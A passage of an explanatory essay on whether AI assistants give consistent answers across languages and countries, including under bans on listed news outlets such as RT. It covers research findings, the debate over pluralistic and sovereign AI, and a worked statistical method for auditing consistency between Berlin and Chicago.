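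Results for Western languages conflict. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on political questionnaires. In Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs changed order compared with English, so a model to the left of another in English could be to its right in French. In the manifesto experiment, by contrast, opinions hardly differed between Western languages even before the extra training.

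The choice of model may explain part of the conflict. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. Mistral's model supported 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The consistency figures exclude refusals. The GPT-5.4 and Claude results show that large differences between languages are avoidable, at least on questions like these.

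These differences exist with or without a filter for listed outlets. Someone who compares an answer in German from Berlin with one in English from Chicago could therefore mistake the effect of language for the effect of the ban.

### Whether regional differences are a fault

Some people want assistants to differ between countries. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build models that serve people with different values instead of imposing one set on everyone. Supporters of sovereign AI want countries to have systems that reflect their own languages, laws and culture, and that a foreign company can't change at will. OpenAI says that few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves, and that governments regularly ask it for systems they can adapt, not just translate.

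Part of their case is about language quality and has little to do with politics. Bergmanis and colleagues estimate that existing models represent the first languages of nearly 170 million Europeans only partially or poorly. In a small test, Google's Gemma 2 made almost ten mistakes per 100 words of Latvian, while Tilde's model made fewer than one. Someone who wants a readable letter in Latvian has a good reason to prefer Tilde's model, whatever they think about source bans.

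Supporters of local models can also argue that a "global" answer is often an American one. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found that when they gave ChatGPT no location, it usually answered as if the user were in the United States. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines the same problem in law and administration, where a model has to assume some country's rules if the user doesn't name one. A single answer about tenants' rights, for example, would be wrong for most users.

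People who want models to give the same facts everywhere worry about what governments will call local values. The Chinese standard lists harm to the national image among the risks that companies must control, and a government could use similar words to demand silence about a massacre. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add that people who use a model in one language can't see what it tells people in another. Newspaper readers can at least buy a foreign paper and compare. People in two countries who argue about a war also need some shared facts.

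The two sides are often talking about different kinds of difference:

| Kind of difference | Example | Should it depend on the country? |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | How many people a missile strike killed | No. If the figure is disputed, everyone should hear about the same dispute. |
| **Value** | Whether conscription is fair | No, but it can depend on what the user asks for. |
| **Tone** | Formal or informal address in German | Yes. |
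| **Source** | Reuters instead of RT | Yes, if the law requires it or the subject is local. |

A question about tenants' rights fits this scheme because a user in Berlin and a user in Chicago are asking about different laws. The assistant should tell each user what the law is where she lives, and it should give both the same answer if they ask about German law.

The main disagreement is about values. Two neighbours in Berlin can disagree about conscription more than the average German and the average American do, though a government may say that its people hold certain values. Adapting to each user's request allows for these differences, while adapting to her country gives everyone there the view of the majority or the government. Supporters of sovereign AI could reply that a model always has some default and that an elected government has a better claim to set it than a company in California.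 That is a fair point about defaults, as long as users can see and change them.

Some differences that look like tone are about fact, such as whether an answer says Crimea "rejoined" Russia or was "annexed" by it. Two answers can also contain only true statements and still leave opposite impressions, because each mentions the civilian deaths on a different side. OpenAI's rule that localization must not change the "balance of facts" is stricter than a rule against false statements, and harder to test.

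### A test of consistency

The test is to ask the model the same questions in two countries and accept differences only where it would otherwise have used a banned outlet. This complements an audit of the ban itself, which can show that RT is missing from answers in Berlin but not whether answers about pensions have also changed.

The main difficulty is that an assistant's answers vary even when nothing else changes, so Chen and Koudas asked every question twice in each setting. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of web domains that both cited by the number that either cited. If one answer cites domains A, B, C and D and the other cites A, B, C and E, the overlap is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. They then subtracted the average overlap between places from the average overlap between repeated runs. A result of 0 means location made no difference beyond the usual variation.

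One study used 300 questions, 100 of which had nothing to do with place, such as which robot vacuum is best. For those 100 questions, the difference in sources between countries was 0.03 for ChatGPT but 0.23 for Gemini. Gemini's sources therefore already depended on the country, and a tester could easily mistake that for the effect of a source ban.

ChatGPT used the location that an application declared and ignored the IP address, while Gemini did the reverse. A tester who changed only the IP address with a VPN would have found ChatGPT almost perfectly consistent without testing how it responds to location, so a careful tester would set both. The researchers used mostly small models through developer interfaces and asked only about commercial topics, so the consumer apps may behave differently on politics.

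A version for source bans could work like this:

1. Use matched testers in Berlin and Chicago, as in an audit of the ban, and ask every question at least twice in each city.
2. Separate the questions for which any Chicago answer used a listed outlet from the rest.
3. Ask people who don't know the cities to judge whether two answers differ in substance. Different wording doesn't count, but a contradiction does, and so does an omission that would change a reader's conclusion.
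4. Compare how often answers differ between the cities with how often they differ between runs in one city.

Suppose 200 of the questions never draw on a listed outlet. The two Berlin runs differ in substance on 18 of them and the two Chicago runs on 22, an average of 10%. Comparing the first run in each city gives 24 differences, and comparing the second runs gives 28, an average of 13%. The gap to explain is therefore only 3 percentage points. A tester who had asked each question only once per city would have concluded from the 24 differences that 12% of answers depend on the country.

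Chance could produce a gap that small. To check, the tester calculates the gap for each question separately and measures how widely these gaps vary. If their standard deviation is 0.30, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × 0.30 / √200 ≈ 0.042

The range is therefore about −1 to 7 points, so the test can't show whether the country matters. With 800 questions, the margin would fall to about 2 points. If the gap were still 3, the range would be about 1 to 5, and the tester could conclude that something other than chance was changing the answers.

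Now suppose that on each of another 100 questions, at least one Chicago answer used a listed outlet. Answers to these questions differ on 12% of questions within a city and 40% between the cities. The ban is expected to cause a gap like this, but someone should still read the answers. A Berlin answer may leave out RT's claim about a strike if it tells the user about the omission, but it may not give a different death toll from the one Reuters reported.

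Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there isn't one. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found no significant differences between five American cities in Google's AI summaries about pregnancy and baby care. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers compared the content for only 100 queries, all within one country. A provider that wants to claim its answers are consistent across countries should first decide how large a difference it would tolerate, then test enough questions to rule out a larger one.

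A provider can also find the cause of a gap more easily than outsiders can. It can repeat the Berlin questions internally with the filter off, which probably doesn't breach the ban because no answer reaches the public. If the 3-point gap disappears, the filter was affecting answers it wasn't meant to affect. If the gap remains, the provider can remove the regional instructions one at a time and then check whether the search tool ranks pages differently in Germany. It should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, the block list or a regional instruction.
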